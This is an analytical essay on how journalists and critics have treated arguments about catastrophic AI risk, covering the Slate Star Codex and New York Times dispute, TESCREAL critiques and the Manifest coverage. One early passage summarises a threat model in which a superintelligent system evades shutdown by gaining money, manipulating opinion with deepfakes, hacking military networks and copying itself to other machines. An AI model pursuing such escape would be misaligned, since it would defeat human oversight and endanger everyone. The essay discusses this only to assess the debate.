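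Merchant dismisses the risk of extinction on the grounds that people are responsible for what AI systems do. He says AI systems have hacked companies and drawn up lists of people to kill because people "programmed, calibrated, and directed them to", not because the systems have minds of their own. This is an important correction to stories that describe software as acting on its own, with no executive to blame. But in using it to answer the argument, he assumes that systems do what their makers direct, which safety advocates dispute.

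The most thorough popular attempt to answer the argument is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues published in Noema magazine in July 2023. They open by calling killer AI a "well-known Hollywood plotline", but they then engage with the argument, which the complaint says journalists don't do. They suppose that superintelligence arrives and ask how it could kill everyone. Species die out, they say, when another species competes with them for resources, hunts them or changes their environment. They argue that superior intelligence is not the deciding factor, because spreading plants probably helped to destroy many animals in the Late Devonian that were more intelligent than plants. In their view, AI does not compete with humans for resources, because humans supply its electricity and chips, and a superintelligence would see that it needed humans.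 It could do without them only after someone had automated mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories, and people could stop at each stage of that long process.

They also compare the case for priority to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite punishment makes even a tiny probability of hell outweigh everything else. The four ask why AI researchers who really believed in the danger would not stop all research, or bomb the data centres. The comparison works against anyone who relies on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, but not against someone who puts the risk at 10%, because ordinary caution is enough to justify acting on a risk that large. Yudkowsky had already given a serious answer to the question about bombing, which the four meant to be absurd.

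Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and readers who dismiss AI companies' warnings as self-interested ought to notice that. They should then judge his claims about biology on their merits, and do the same with the warnings.

Swoboda and colleagues also examine the checkpoints, dividing them by whether they come before or after superintelligence exists. They think most of the later ones would fail. A system far better than people at planning and persuasion could earn money on financial markets, sway public opinion with persuasive posts and deepfakes, break into military networks, and copy itself to other machines before someone switched it off. A weakness of their reply is that it defines the system as having nearly every ability it would need. Richards and colleagues had asked the more specific question of how it would keep the chip factories running after the people were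 gone.

The checkpoint before superintelligence is more promising. Pinker advised simply not building a doomsday computer, but that works only if people recognise a dangerous system in advance and all refrain from building it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both conditions, because new abilities have surprised developers before and no leading laboratory joined the pause of 2023. The calls for a slowdown in September 2026 make cooperation look somewhat less hopeless than it did when they wrote, though Legum's finding that Anthropic had not visibly slowed down is a reason not to read too much into those calls.

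They also take up a view common in expert quotations, that the problem is human folly rather than machines. On this view, an existential danger would arise only through some human failing, such as carelessness or malice. Society can therefore prevent it by working on those failings, which it should do anyway, and need not put many resources into studying scenarios of machine takeover. The last step is weak because someone has to study how the fatal scenarios would go to know which kinds of carelessness could be fatal. Defenders could avoid this objection by counting every possible mistake as human folly, but then the claim is true of all technology and gives no guidance on what to do.

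Swoboda and colleagues noticed that scepticism of this sort appeared mostly in newspapers, blogs and interviews, and that scholars had rarely set it out carefully. This partly excuses the journalists, because a reporter in 2023 could find plenty of people who would call the extinction argument a "distraction", but far fewer who had written down which premise they rejected and why. However, the Noema essay was available by that July, and a columnist who disliked the argument could have given one of its reasons in a single paragraph.

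## The New York Times and Slate Star Codex, 2020 to 2024

In June 2020, Cade Metz, a technology reporter at The New York Times, was working on an article about Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, and its readers. Alexander (2020) wrote that Metz had told him it would be a "mostly positive piece" about an interesting gathering place for people in tech that had been ahead of others on some aspects of the coronavirus. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, spent many hours answering Metz's questions. In *A grand anticlimax*, Aaronson (2021) recalls Metz saying that the rationalists' early alarm about the virus had helped draw him to the story.

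The article the Times published eight months later left out the virus and was much less friendly. Rationalists have complained about it ever since. Nearly everyone involved has published an account, so readers can check the complaint line by line, which is rare in disputes of this kind.

The dispute began when Metz found the blogger's surname and told him that the article would include it. "Scott Alexander" is his real first and middle name, and he practised psychiatry under his full name. Alexander objected that patients who could read their psychiatrist's daily thoughts about everything would have too personal a relationship with him. He also feared for his safety because he had received a small number of death threats. In *Popular science blog closes after New York Times journalist threatens to blow anonymity*, Keys (2020) summarised Alexander's account, in which the reporter was dismissive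 about the danger.

On 22 June, Alexander deleted the blog and posted a notice explaining why. By his count, 513,000 people read the notice, and hundreds or perhaps thousands cancelled their Times subscriptions. About 8,000 signed a petition asking the paper to leave out his surname. Metz later wrote that he woke the next day to a flood of abuse, and that readers of the blog had shared his address and phone number on Twitter.

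The Times did not publish its article that summer. Alexander quit his job, started his own practice, and in early 2021 began a new blog, Astral Codex Ten, under his full name, Scott Siskind. He disclosed the surname himself, under pressure, some weeks before the Times printed it in Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", on 13 February 2021.

### Whether to print the name

Metz gave his side three years later, in a March 2024 interview with Zack Davis, a member of the rationalist community who thought the article was bad. They had met that February at a protest against AI development. In the transcript, *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex* (Davis, 2024), Davis asks what public interest there was in the surname. Metz answers that Alexander was influential, so he was worth writing about, and that a newspaper leaves out facts about such a person only for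 a very good reason, as when someone is in a war zone or in real danger. He says that the Times had "countless discussions" about it. In his view, psychiatric ethics were Alexander's problem, since Alexander had chosen to be both a psychiatrist and a very popular blogger. He adds that it took him less than five minutes to find the name.

Metz's argument that the blog's influence justified naming its author is good. He pointed out that the blog had even come up in OpenAI's response to a lawsuit by Elon Musk, and few people would expect a newspaper to profile an influential writer without saying who he is. The fact that Metz could get from the blog to Alexander's name in five minutes proves less. Alexander was worried that patients who searched for his name might find the blog, and an article in the Times would have made that very easy.

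Jackson (2020), in *Why is the New York Times threatening to reveal blogger Scott Alexander's true identity?*, noted that the Times allowed anonymous sources only as a last resort. This policy was sensible, but it was aimed mainly at people commenting on somebody else's affairs, whereas Alexander was the subject of the story. Jackson saw no obvious justification for printing Alexander's name, but he also noted that Alexander's defenders were relying on Alexander's word about what the Times intended. The paper might have thought his identity too important to the story to leave out. Its only public statement was that it did not comment on what it might publish.

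### The sentence about Charles Murray

Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself with Charles Murray" in one post. Metz described Murray as having linked race and IQ in *The Bell Curve*, which Murray co-wrote. In the next sentence, he wrote that Alexander had noted in another post that Murray believes Black people "are genetically less intelligent than white people." Most readers would conclude that Alexander agreed with Murray about race.

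The first post, from May 2016, discusses three articles about poverty. Alexander reprints the paragraph that mentions Murray in *Statement on New York Times Article*. In it, Alexander writes that Murray was the only public figure he could think of who shared his quadrant in a scheme of views about poverty. Both men doubted that anyone could teach a 55-year-old trucker from Kentucky to write code. The paragraph does not mention race, and it ends, "His solution is a basic income guarantee, and I guess that's mine too." Another blog, Assistant Village Idiot (2016), quoted the passage the same month, which shows that Alexander did not change it afterwards.

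Alexander is a little too kind to himself in his summary, where he says the Times had merely pointed out that he agreed with Murray that "poverty was bad". In the paragraph he also says that neither of them would "dare reduce all class differences to heredity", which suggests that both attributed some of the differences to it, and that Murray probably wasn't hopeful about the trucker's children. Aaronson, defending him, calls the position "hereditarian leftism". So the two men agreed about class and heredity as well as money. Metz could have written, accurately and in fewer words than he used, that Alexander agreed with Murray that retraining would fail many poor people and that the state should guarantee them an income.

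Metz treated another post similarly, reporting that Alexander had described some feminists as something close to Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Alexander replies that he was writing in 2014 about a specific group, whom he accused of bullying people until they were suicidal. By 2017 he had crossed out the line and asked people to stop quoting it out of context. He had written more than 1,500 other posts, and he thought it telling that Metz picked this one. A reporter can fairly quote a sentence that its author regrets, but should normally mention that the author regrets it.

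Aaronson doesn't think Metz wrote anything false, but he complains that the article "constantly insinuates" bad beliefs and motives through its word choice and omissions. Robby Soave thinks Metz did write something false. In Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says*, he points to a passage about James Damore, whom Google fired over a memo on why so few of its technical staff were women. Metz wrote that Damore blamed biological differences, "not anything else", but Damore had used qualifiers such as "may in part explain". This looks like a plain error that fact-checkers should have caught. Most of the other objections are about true sentences that together suggest something false.

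### What Kelsey Piper asked for

Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who knew the rationalists well, spoke to Metz by phone while he was reporting the story. Metz wrote that he had promised her rigour and fairness, "but she felt that discussing both critics and supporters could be unfair." By his account, she told him he needed to "somehow prove statistically which side was right."

Davis doubted that Piper would accept this summary of her view, and asked her. Her answer appears as an editor's note in the interview. Piper says she and Metz were discussing whether Slate Star Codex was a "gateway" to right-wing extremism. She says she told him that she wasn't a huge fan of "both sides" journalism, in which a reporter finds one person with each opinion, and that journalists had a duty to work out what was true. She suggested that he check the "gateway" claim using the blog's annual reader survey,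 surveys of other groups, or traffic figures for right-wing sites.

The two accounts agree that she criticised setting critics against supporters and that she recommended statistics. But Metz left out the question that the statistics were meant to answer, so she seems to be demanding that he prove one side right about everything before he may quote a critic. The missing question shows that she was giving a fellow reporter a practical tip about one checkable claim. The word "somehow" makes her request sound impossible, although by her account she had told him where to look.

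Metz says he went over everything with Piper before publication and that she objected only afterwards. The editor's note doesn't say whether she agrees. She was recalling a phone call from years earlier, and she admits she doesn't remember every suggestion she made. Neither has produced a recording.

Her suggestions were good, though they would not have settled the matter. A survey can show how many readers hold far-right views, but not whether they held them before they found the blog. Testing for a gateway would mean following the same readers over several years. Some numbers would still have been better than none, because "gateway" is a claim about cause and effect and the article, as Aaronson describes it, gave the idea enormous space. He says he told Metz about readers who moved in the other direction, including some whom Alexander talked out of voting for Trump, and that none of this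 appeared. In Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith adds that the technology industry as a whole had moved left, citing its leaders' support for Black Lives Matter and their decision to ban Trump from their platforms. That is evidence against the idea that the blog had captured Silicon Valley, but it doesn't show much about what happened to individual readers.

### Metz's defence

Davis raised the Murray passage with Metz and called it guilt by association. Metz agreed that a writer can quote someone on one subject without sharing all his views. He then said, "It's also true that what I wrote was true," and added that readers could interpret it in different ways. He said a lot of unpublished reporting had shown him that Alexander and his community often discussed race and intelligence while "dancing around" the subject. He saw it as his job to give due weight both to people who thought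 they should be free to explore such ideas and to people who thought that dangerous. He found it ironic that people who believe in discussing everything thought he should not have discussed this. He said that the Times had fact-checked the piece, and that he had tried hard to be accurate and felt he had succeeded.

The irony is real, and it weakens the argument that a newspaper should have left the subject alone. But Davis's objection was narrower. He was happy for Metz to write about race and intelligence, and complained only that the post Metz cited was about something else. Fact-checking does not address that objection either. A checker would confirm that Alexander aligned himself with Murray in that post and that Murray proposed a link between race and IQ, but would not have to consider what readers would infer from seeing the two facts together.

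The unpublished reporting is a better defence because it suggests that the inference was correct. If so, Metz chose poor evidence for a sound conclusion. Readers could not have known that, since they had only the printed evidence.

### Evidence on Metz's side

Some of the missing evidence came out in 2021, when a man who had corresponded with Alexander published an email he said Alexander had sent him in February 2014. *The Scott Alexander Email* (Segyges, 2026) reprints it with hostile commentary. The email explains why Alexander thought the neoreactionaries, a small online movement opposed to democracy and equality, were worth reading. His list of things they had right began with "HBD", short for human biodiversity, the belief that human groups differ genetically in traits such as intelligence. He called it "probably partially correct or at least very non-provably not-correct", and linked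 to a long post about differences in intelligence between Black and white Americans. He asked the recipient never to tell anyone he had said this.

David Thorstad, a philosopher who writes critically about effective altruism, later reviewed Alexander's writing on race and used the email as a main source. He could not confirm that it was genuine. He asked publicly for denials and received none, and Alexander declined to comment when Thorstad wrote to him. If the email is genuine, it fits Metz's description of a man dancing around a subject, and the Murray sentences left a less unfair impression than Alexander's supporters believed. The email was private and was written seven years before the article. Metz did not mention it in his interview with Davis, so there is no reason to count it as part of his reporting.

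Thorstad's review is careful in some places and credits Alexander with a long public attack on neoreaction, the "Anti-Reactionary FAQ" of 2013. In other places it repeats Metz's mistake. Thorstad treats it as troubling that Alexander once said he would make Murray "welfare czar", but the remark comes from a largely joking list of government appointments. In the same list, the unidentified inventor of Bitcoin runs the Treasury and Bernie Sanders becomes vice president to discourage Republicans from impeachment. Thorstad already had the email and hardly needed the list as evidence.

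Metz also had documents about other people. After the news site TechCrunch ran an article linking neoreactionaries, rationalists and Silicon Valley, the investor Balaji Srinivasan emailed Curtis Yarvin, the best-known neoreactionary writer, about how to respond. According to Metz's article, as quoted by Boing Boing (2021), Srinivasan suggested that it might be interesting to "sic the Dark Enlightenment audience on a single vulnerable hostile reporter". This was a real scoop, and it justified some concern about how parts of the technology world treat the press. But Alexander was not part of the exchange, which is evidence about him only if readers already accept that he belongs with Srinivasan and Yarvin.

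Will Wilkinson wrote the most sympathetic account of Metz's position. He had known the rationalists' circle since its early days, counted some of Alexander's supporters as close friends, and expected his essay to lose him some goodwill. He asked readers to imagine the affair from the reporter's side. Metz proposes a routine article, his subject deletes a famous website over the use of his name, and strangers then pass around Metz's home address. Wilkinson thought any competent reporter would wonder what Alexander was afraid of. In Wilkinson's view, Metz brought up Murray, the feminists and the neoreactionaries because Alexander would not want his patients and employer to associate him with them, which would explain why he deleted the site.

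Wilkinson's account explains Metz's choice of material without assuming malice. But it attributes to Alexander a motive that he denies and that Metz never stated in print. Wilkinson says that the paper's rules did not allow Metz to speculate about motives, so Metz laid out the facts and let readers decide. Wilkinson describes the method fairly, but it works only when the facts are complete, and a reader who doesn't know that the post was about a basic income cannot judge it.

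### The questions people ran together

Many of the people who argued about the article were answering different questions. Tanner Greer, an essayist who writes mostly about China and strategy, listed them in The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed*:

1. Was it right to reveal Alexander's surname?
2. Did the article misrepresent the blog, the rationalists or their ties to Silicon Valley?
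3. If it did, was that a planned "hit job", or is there a better explanation?
4. May journalists upend the lives of the people they cover, and may those people make journalists pay for it?
5. Is the problem peculiar to the Times or common to American journalism?
6. Do technology leaders expect reporters to act as publicists, or are reporters biased against technology?
7. Does the affair prove that Silicon Valley should replace the old institutions of the East Coast?

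An answer to one does not commit anyone to an answer to the next. Srinivasan, who wanted the old institutions replaced, stood to gain if people who were angry about the surname slid from the first question to the last. Greer himself thought that naming Alexander was wrong and that the article misrepresented its subject, but he called talk of a hit job "silly and conspiratorial". He left the last three questions for another day. (He was not neutral, and says so: he had helped to organise the petition, although he is no rationalist.)

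The question of motive matters most for the wider complaint about journalists. Alexander believed the Times had misrepresented him in retaliation. He said people "in the know" had warned him that the paper would publish something as negative as possible once it had an excuse. They were making a prediction, and he does not say that any of them had seen an instruction to do this. A few weeks earlier, in the essay that launched his new blog, he had written that the piece probably did not begin as an attack, and that Metz's later decision to interview his enemies was not necessarily sinister. A negative article was consistent with either view. Matthew Yglesias, a political writer, called the article "terrible" in Slow Boring but found Alexander's account of it too conspiratorial.

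Greer instead proposes that Metz fitted an unfamiliar group into a story his paper was already telling. Journalists have to leave most things out, and a reporter who expects online subcultures to lead to the far right will notice evidence for that. Greer quotes a former Times film editor who said that editors there, unlike those at the Los Angeles Times, sometimes planned a narrative for each beat a year ahead and had reporters find stories to match. He was one man recalling a different desk, so his account shows only that this could happen. Still, Greer's explanation requires fewer people to have behaved badly than Alexander's does, and it accounts for both the Piper paraphrase and the Murray sentence. A reporter who thinks he is weighing critics against supporters could easily mistake a suggestion about survey data for a request to drop the critics.

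On the fourth question, Greer was much harder on journalists. He wrote that an article like this may be one of half a dozen a reporter is working on, but its subjects go through it once in a lifetime, and it determines what a search engine will show about them. He concluded that communities should be ready to hit back, and he had little sympathy for editors whose inboxes filled with angry email. That seems reasonable for letters and cancelled subscriptions, but it doesn't justify publishing a reporter's home address.

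### How little of it was about AI

The article had little to do with catastrophic AI risk. Alexander answers four charges in his statement, none of which concerns AI. They are about Murray, the feminists, women in technology, and his supposed links to right-wing figures such as the investor Peter Thiel. Only two of the 14 objections Aaronson lists directly concern AI risk.

One of Aaronson's complaints is that Metz called Eliezer Yudkowsky a "polemicist and self-described AI researcher". Aaronson concedes that Yudkowsky lacks the usual credentials, but says readers would have drawn a different lesson if Metz had added that recognised experts, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, credit Yudkowsky with a central role in the AI safety movement. The criticism is fair, because with this description Metz tells readers how seriously to take Yudkowsky without giving them any way to judge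 his argument.

Aaronson's other objection is weaker. Metz wrote that the founders of DeepMind, like the rationalists, believed AI "could end up turning against humanity", and that because of this belief they felt they were among the only people prepared to build it safely. Aaronson calls this a "brilliant" way of making a concern for safety sound vaguely sinister. But Metz was describing something real, since the same fear later helped lead to the founding of OpenAI. Metz can be faulted for leaving out why anyone held the belief. In the passages critics quote, he mentions the fear as one more trait of an odd group and does not engage with the argument for catastrophic risk.

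Greer's essay contains a better example of the dismissal that safety advocates complain about. In a footnote, he says that if he had wanted to criticise the rationalists, he would have written about how they keep urging people to give part of their income to "stopping Skynet", a reference to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. "If this is not a grift, what is?" he asks. He thinks the Times did not even notice the idea because it is so absurd and so far outside the paper's usual story. Greer was one of the rationalists' ablest defenders against Metz, yet he dismissed their concern about AI as science fiction and accused them of fraud without giving a reason for either. Metz, the reporter they resented, had at least stated what they believed.

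### "Don't talk to journalists"

The episode left rationalists wary of talking to journalists, or at least to Metz. When Davis first met Metz, he told him that people in his circles said, "Don't talk to journalists." Some of them later corrected Davis, saying that talking to journalists made sense, but not to Metz, whom they considered "unusually hostile and untrustworthy". Avoiding one reporter after a bad experience is ordinary prudence, but avoiding all of them treats a single article as a fair sample of the press. Greer and Davis both thought The New Yorker had covered the same people far more fairly, though Metz did not think it had been fair to him.

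Some of the distrust predated the article. When Aaronson suggested people for Metz to interview in 2020, before the quarrel over the surname became public, some refused, and a few were livid that he had passed on their email addresses. After publication, Aaronson at first wrote that he would keep talking to journalists, even Metz, but his readers argued with him. One advised treating an interview like a conversation with the police, since a reporter can always find five words that look bad, however many good answers surround them. Another said that people who might lose their jobs could not risk being as open as a tenured professor. Aaronson returned to the question two days later in *On standing up sans backbone* (2021), and added a note to the earlier post saying that the commenters had changed his mind.

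It is hard to say how many safety advocates follow the advice, since the evidence consists of comment threads and what Davis heard from friends. The advice is risky for people with an argument to explain, because a reporter who cannot get an explanation from those who believe in the danger will probably take one from their critics or do without. Talking to a reporter does not guarantee that the explanation will be printed, though. Aaronson had told Metz nearly everything that he later found missing from the article. Under the transcript, some commenters congratulated Davis on getting the interview, but one objected that he was training Metz to attack the AI safety scene more skilfully. Because Davis ignored the advice, Metz's reasons and Piper's side of the phone call are now on the record together.

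## Coverage that describes safety advocates as a cult

In his 2021 article, Metz mentioned the fear of AI as one trait of an odd group. Other writers have since focused on the group itself and described it as a religion or a cult.

Critics with opposing views on AI describe safety advocates as a cult. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. A 20-year-old man now faces 13 felony charges, including attempted murder. He had called himself an "AI safetyist" and named Yudkowsky as an influence, and his parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Yudkowsky and most other safety advocates condemned the attack. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wants AI built fast and with little regulation, posted a photo of Charles Manson the same day and wrote that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were responsible for their followers'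 violence. *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), a Religion News Service article, covers the exchange while discussing a theory that Andreessen and the safety advocates share the same faith.

### Seven terms and their ancestry

The theory is TESCREAL. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru introduced the acronym in 2023, and the journal First Monday published their full case in April 2024. The letters stand for seven beliefs or movements:

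- *Transhumanism* holds that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the body, the mind and the human lifespan.
- *Extropianism* was a movement of the 1990s whose members discussed AI, uploading minds to computers and settling other planets when those ideas were still radical.
- *Singularitarianism* is the belief that superhuman AI would be a good thing and that people should help bring it about.
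- *Cosmism*, in its modern form, looks forward to humans merging with their technology and spreading through space.
- *Rationalism* and *effective altruism* are the two communities to which many safety advocates belong.
- *Longtermism* treats improving the far future as a key moral priority.

Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was an outspoken eugenicist. They argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices are still widespread among people trying to build AGI. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, says the resulting AI systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while their makers use words like "safety" to "evade accountability".

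The paper also makes an argument unrelated to ancestry. According to its abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, engineers can test a system built for a specific application, but nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. Gebru and Torres therefore want researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can write safety protocols.

Many safety advocates would agree with most of that. The fourth step of their own argument is that if nobody can test a system before it becomes powerful enough to resist correction, the first failure may be impossible to recover from. Yudkowsky also wants people to stop trying to build AGI.

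The claim about eugenics supports the same conclusion more weakly. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and also developed regression, a statistical method that researchers now use to detect discrimination in software. Regression works regardless of what Galton believed. A history of prejudice is a good reason to check whether a system discriminates, or to survey its builders' attitudes, but it can't replace either.

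### Who belongs in the bundle

James Hughes, a sociologist who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, criticizes the TESCREAL theory from the left. He has argued for a democratic kind of transhumanism since at least 2004. He and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, wrote the essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", and they were still making that argument on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). They share some of Gebru and Torres's criticisms, especially of the technology elite. But they say the theory leaves out the progressive wing of each philosophy and that the philosophies are a loose set of ideas, not the work of a cabal.

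"Conspiracy theory" is too strong, because ideas can spread through overlapping groups of friends without anyone plotting, and most of the seven labels would fit Yudkowsky or Bostrom. Hughes is right about the progressive wing, though, and is a good example of it.

The fullest reply comes from Ozy Brennan, a rationalist and effective altruist writer, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published by Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan begins by conceding that even fierce opponents in the AI debate share many assumptions. Yudkowsky wants AI research paused indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that people who delay it have blood on their hands. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon get very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would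 seem to a medieval peasant to agree about nearly everything, since both believe in voting, free criticism of rulers and equal laws. An outsider would need someone to explain these shared assumptions in order to follow the quarrel.

Brennan complains that Torres then treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism. The distinction matters because the argument for catastrophic AI risk doesn't depend on any of the seven beliefs. Its four steps are about what AI can do and whether people can control it, so someone who dismisses space colonization and expects to live a normal lifespan can accept all four.

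Longtermism seems the most likely exception. Torres has written that for a longtermist, the worst part of an AI apocalypse would be the trillions of future people who would never exist, rather than the eight billion deaths. Some philosophers do reason that way, but eight billion deaths are enough to make the danger matter to anyone who thinks it reasonably likely. Brennan says that safety advocates generally expect powerful AI well before 2100, and that no significant number of them are relying on a one-in-a-billion chance. On this account, they and Torres disagree mainly about the facts, because whether people worry more about AI or something else depends on whether they think AI could kill everyone within 30 years.

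Brennan is less careful towards the end. Torres has called for people to slow or halt technological innovation, and Brennan spends several paragraphs on the benefits of technology and economic growth, such as preventing child deaths and keeping many disabled people alive. This may be a fair objection to Torres's politics, but it is a poor objection to TESCREAL, since Torres could be wrong about innovation and still be right about what people in Silicon Valley believe. Brennan explains where the criticism comes from instead of answering it, which is roughly what safety advocates accuse Torres of doing.

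*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, goes further and traces the critics' own talk of millenarian cults to twentieth-century quarrels over Christian postmillennialism, the belief that Christ will return after a golden age on earth. Even if this genealogy and the critics' genealogy of safety advocates' ideas were both accurate, they would not show whether AI is dangerous.

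Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that TESCREAL was "highly polemical" and left out strands of AI's history that did not fit. One such strand is the argument about AI risk, which goes back to I. J. Good in 1965, whereas Torres dates the worldview's development from the late 1980s. Torres replied that polemic was in the eye of the beholder, and that people had good reason to be upset about a movement so powerful and "often racist".

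### The Guardian and the Manifest conference

In June 2024 The Guardian published a story by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston whose headline said Sam Bankman-Fried had funded a group with "racist ties". The group was Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that runs Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley where rationalists hold events. The trustees of FTX, Bankman-Fried's bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, were suing Lightcone to recover nearly $5 million. Lighthaven had just hosted Manifest, a festival nominally about prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Wilson and Winston named several of its speakers and connected them with racism, misogyny or eugenics.

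*In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024), an attendee's article in Quillette, listed factual errors in The Guardian's story. Wilson and Winston had described Manifund, which gives out grants, as a prediction market, and had misidentified the organisation behind the company that owns the hotel. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, said that no FTX money had gone into buying Lighthaven and that he had never received the request for comment he had reportedly left unanswered. According to Quillette, The Guardian took nearly two days to make corrections, although many people had pointed out the mistakes immediately.

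The mistake about the money is less clear than the others. The trustees alleged in their court complaint that FTX's foundation had wired two payments of $500,000 as a deposit on the hotel. A newspaper may report a plaintiff's claim as long as readers can tell that it is an allegation and that the other side denies it. Even after the corrections, The Guardian's article did not include Habryka's denial until the tenth paragraph.

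The headline attached "racist ties" to Lightcone, although most of the evidence was about people Manifest's organisers had invited to a venue Lightcone rents out. Other outlets made this worse. People of Color in Tech's headline *FTX Trustees Accuse Sam Bankman-Fried Of Funding A Group With Racist Ties* (2024) attributes The Guardian's description to the trustees, whose accusation was that Bankman-Fried had misused money.

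Wilson and Winston's claims about the speakers were better supported. In *Why so many racists at Manifest?* (2024), Manifest's organisers acknowledged the "uncomfortable fact" that they had invited a handful of controversial people. In *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024*, an attendee who found the crowd friendly and clever wrote that these speakers had drawn a significant number of people whose main interest was eugenics and similar topics. Quillette's writer objects that The Guardian called one speaker, Jonathan Anomaly, a eugenicist without explaining that he defends voluntary choices such as screening embryos, not forced sterilisation. The reporters should have included that explanation, but they had grounds for the label, since Anomaly had published a paper called "Defending Eugenics".

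Some rationalists saw the corrections as a way to avoid the subject. In a LessWrong discussion, *Guardian article covering Lightcone Infrastructure*, one commenter wrote that Habryka had pointed out several inaccuracies but had not refuted the core issue. Habryka answered that he had only tried to correct mistakes that were easy to verify. He thought most of the rest was wrong too, but wanted to discuss it a week or two later, when fewer angry people were around.

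None of this is about whether AI is dangerous, and Wilson and Winston did not claim that it was. They described the "Tescreal" movements as influential with Altman, Andreessen and Musk. Andreessen is the main patron of effective accelerationism, a movement for rapid and unregulated AI development that began partly as mockery of effective altruism. One of the speakers they criticised ran an accelerationist nonprofit, so a reader who held his views against safety advocates would be blaming them for the views of an opponent.

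### A "techno-religion" in Berkeley

Metz wrote about the rationalists again in "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion", a Times article published on 4 August 2025. He described Lighthaven as an old hotel that had become a "temple" to the pursuit of AI and the future of humanity. *Tech cult compound rises in Berkeley*, a post about the article in the newsletter The Nerd Reich, called Lighthaven a compound and added a photo of Bankman-Fried in prison.

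Zack Davis, who had questioned Metz about the 2021 article, interviewed him again eight days after publication. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, Davis (2025) asks about two phrases. Metz had written of the rationalists' "near-religious concerns about A.I.", and Davis thought "concerns" alone would have informed readers just as well. In an audio commentary, Metz had also said there was "no hard evidence" that AI would soon match the human brain, and that the claim was "an argument based on faith". Davis replied that people had written hundreds of thousands of words giving their reasons, and that a reporter could say experts disagreed with those reasons, or even that the people were deluding themselves, but calling the reasons faith was a different claim.

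Metz said that nobody knows how to get from present systems to one that could destroy humanity, and that his job was to make this gap plain to laypeople. He called it "a leap of faith". When Davis asked whether he saw the difference between an uncertain argument and a leap of faith, he answered, "I didn't say that."

As an example of evidence, Davis said that METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had found that the length of the tasks they could complete was doubling every seven months. Metz reasonably answered that trends sometimes slow or stop, and that METR had also found AI tools slowing programmers down. He then said that the trend lines were "logarithmic, they're not exponential", and Davis did not challenge this. But anything that doubles at regular intervals is growing exponentially. It makes a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale, which may be what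 Metz had in mind.

METR's later estimates showed faster doubling. Metz could not have known this in 2025, and it does not prove that AI will kill anyone, but it does make "faith" look like the wrong word for people who were extrapolating from measurements. If Metz had said in the article what he told Davis, that there are trend lines and arguments but nobody knows how to get there, he would have given readers an accurate summary with a sceptical slant.

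His best defence was that members of the community describe themselves in the same religious terms, and often stronger ones. A commenter under the transcript added that "near-religious" may sound less insulting to Times readers than to rationalists, many of whom think of religion as belief without evidence. To a churchgoer, it might suggest only that the concern is about the end of the world and makes heavy moral demands. That may be true of "near-religious", but it is a weak defence of "an argument based on faith", which came straight after a statement that there was no hard evidence.

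The religious angle is a legitimate subject for reporters. The Immanent Frame's *The Future of the Religious Past* (2026), an essay for scholars of religion, describes Silicon Valley's "techno-religion" as a challenge to the sociological assumption that religion and technology clash. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, told Religion News Service that it was more influential than most of the world's religions. Metz handled the theme better in May 2026, in an article about how people at the centre of the industry dismissed Pope Leo's warnings. In a passage quoted in New Savanna's *Building a machine God* (2026), Jeremy Nixon, who co-founded a San Francisco house where many AI researchers gathered, says he has met a generation of scientists who shunned traditional religion in favour of technology. The comparison comes from a named source who knows the people he describes, so readers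 can decide how far to trust him.

### Coverage that rationalists accepted

Greer and Davis preferred The New Yorker's treatment of the rationalists. Lewis-Kraus wrote in *Slate Star Codex and Silicon Valley’s War Against the Media*, during the 2020 quarrel over Alexander's surname, that the rationalists, "despite their fixation with cognitive bias", had seen a sinister pattern in a series of accidents. He described Alexander as the "mascot and a martyr" of a wider fight against the Times. This was sharp criticism, but it addressed something the rationalists had actually done. Greer and Davis's preference for it suggests that at least some rationalists mind direct criticism less than insinuation.

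In March 2024, the same magazine published Andrew Marantz's *Among the AI Doomsayers*, a profile of people who fear AI. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk, lists the article among its press coverage. This is only a weak sign of approval, because organisations list press coverage for many reasons, including the prestige of the magazine, but it does show that the center was willing to send visitors to an article with "doomsayers" in the title.

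### The cults that insiders describe

Davis thought Metz's 2025 article was unfair to the rationalists, but the San Francisco news site SFist thought it was far too kind. In *NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025), SFist complained that Metz discussed the movement's "arguably cult-y" ways without mentioning the "probably actual cult" that had come out of it. It meant the Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists whom reports have linked to six violent deaths. SFist also wondered, without offering evidence, whether a rationalist had asked someone senior at the Times for a favour.

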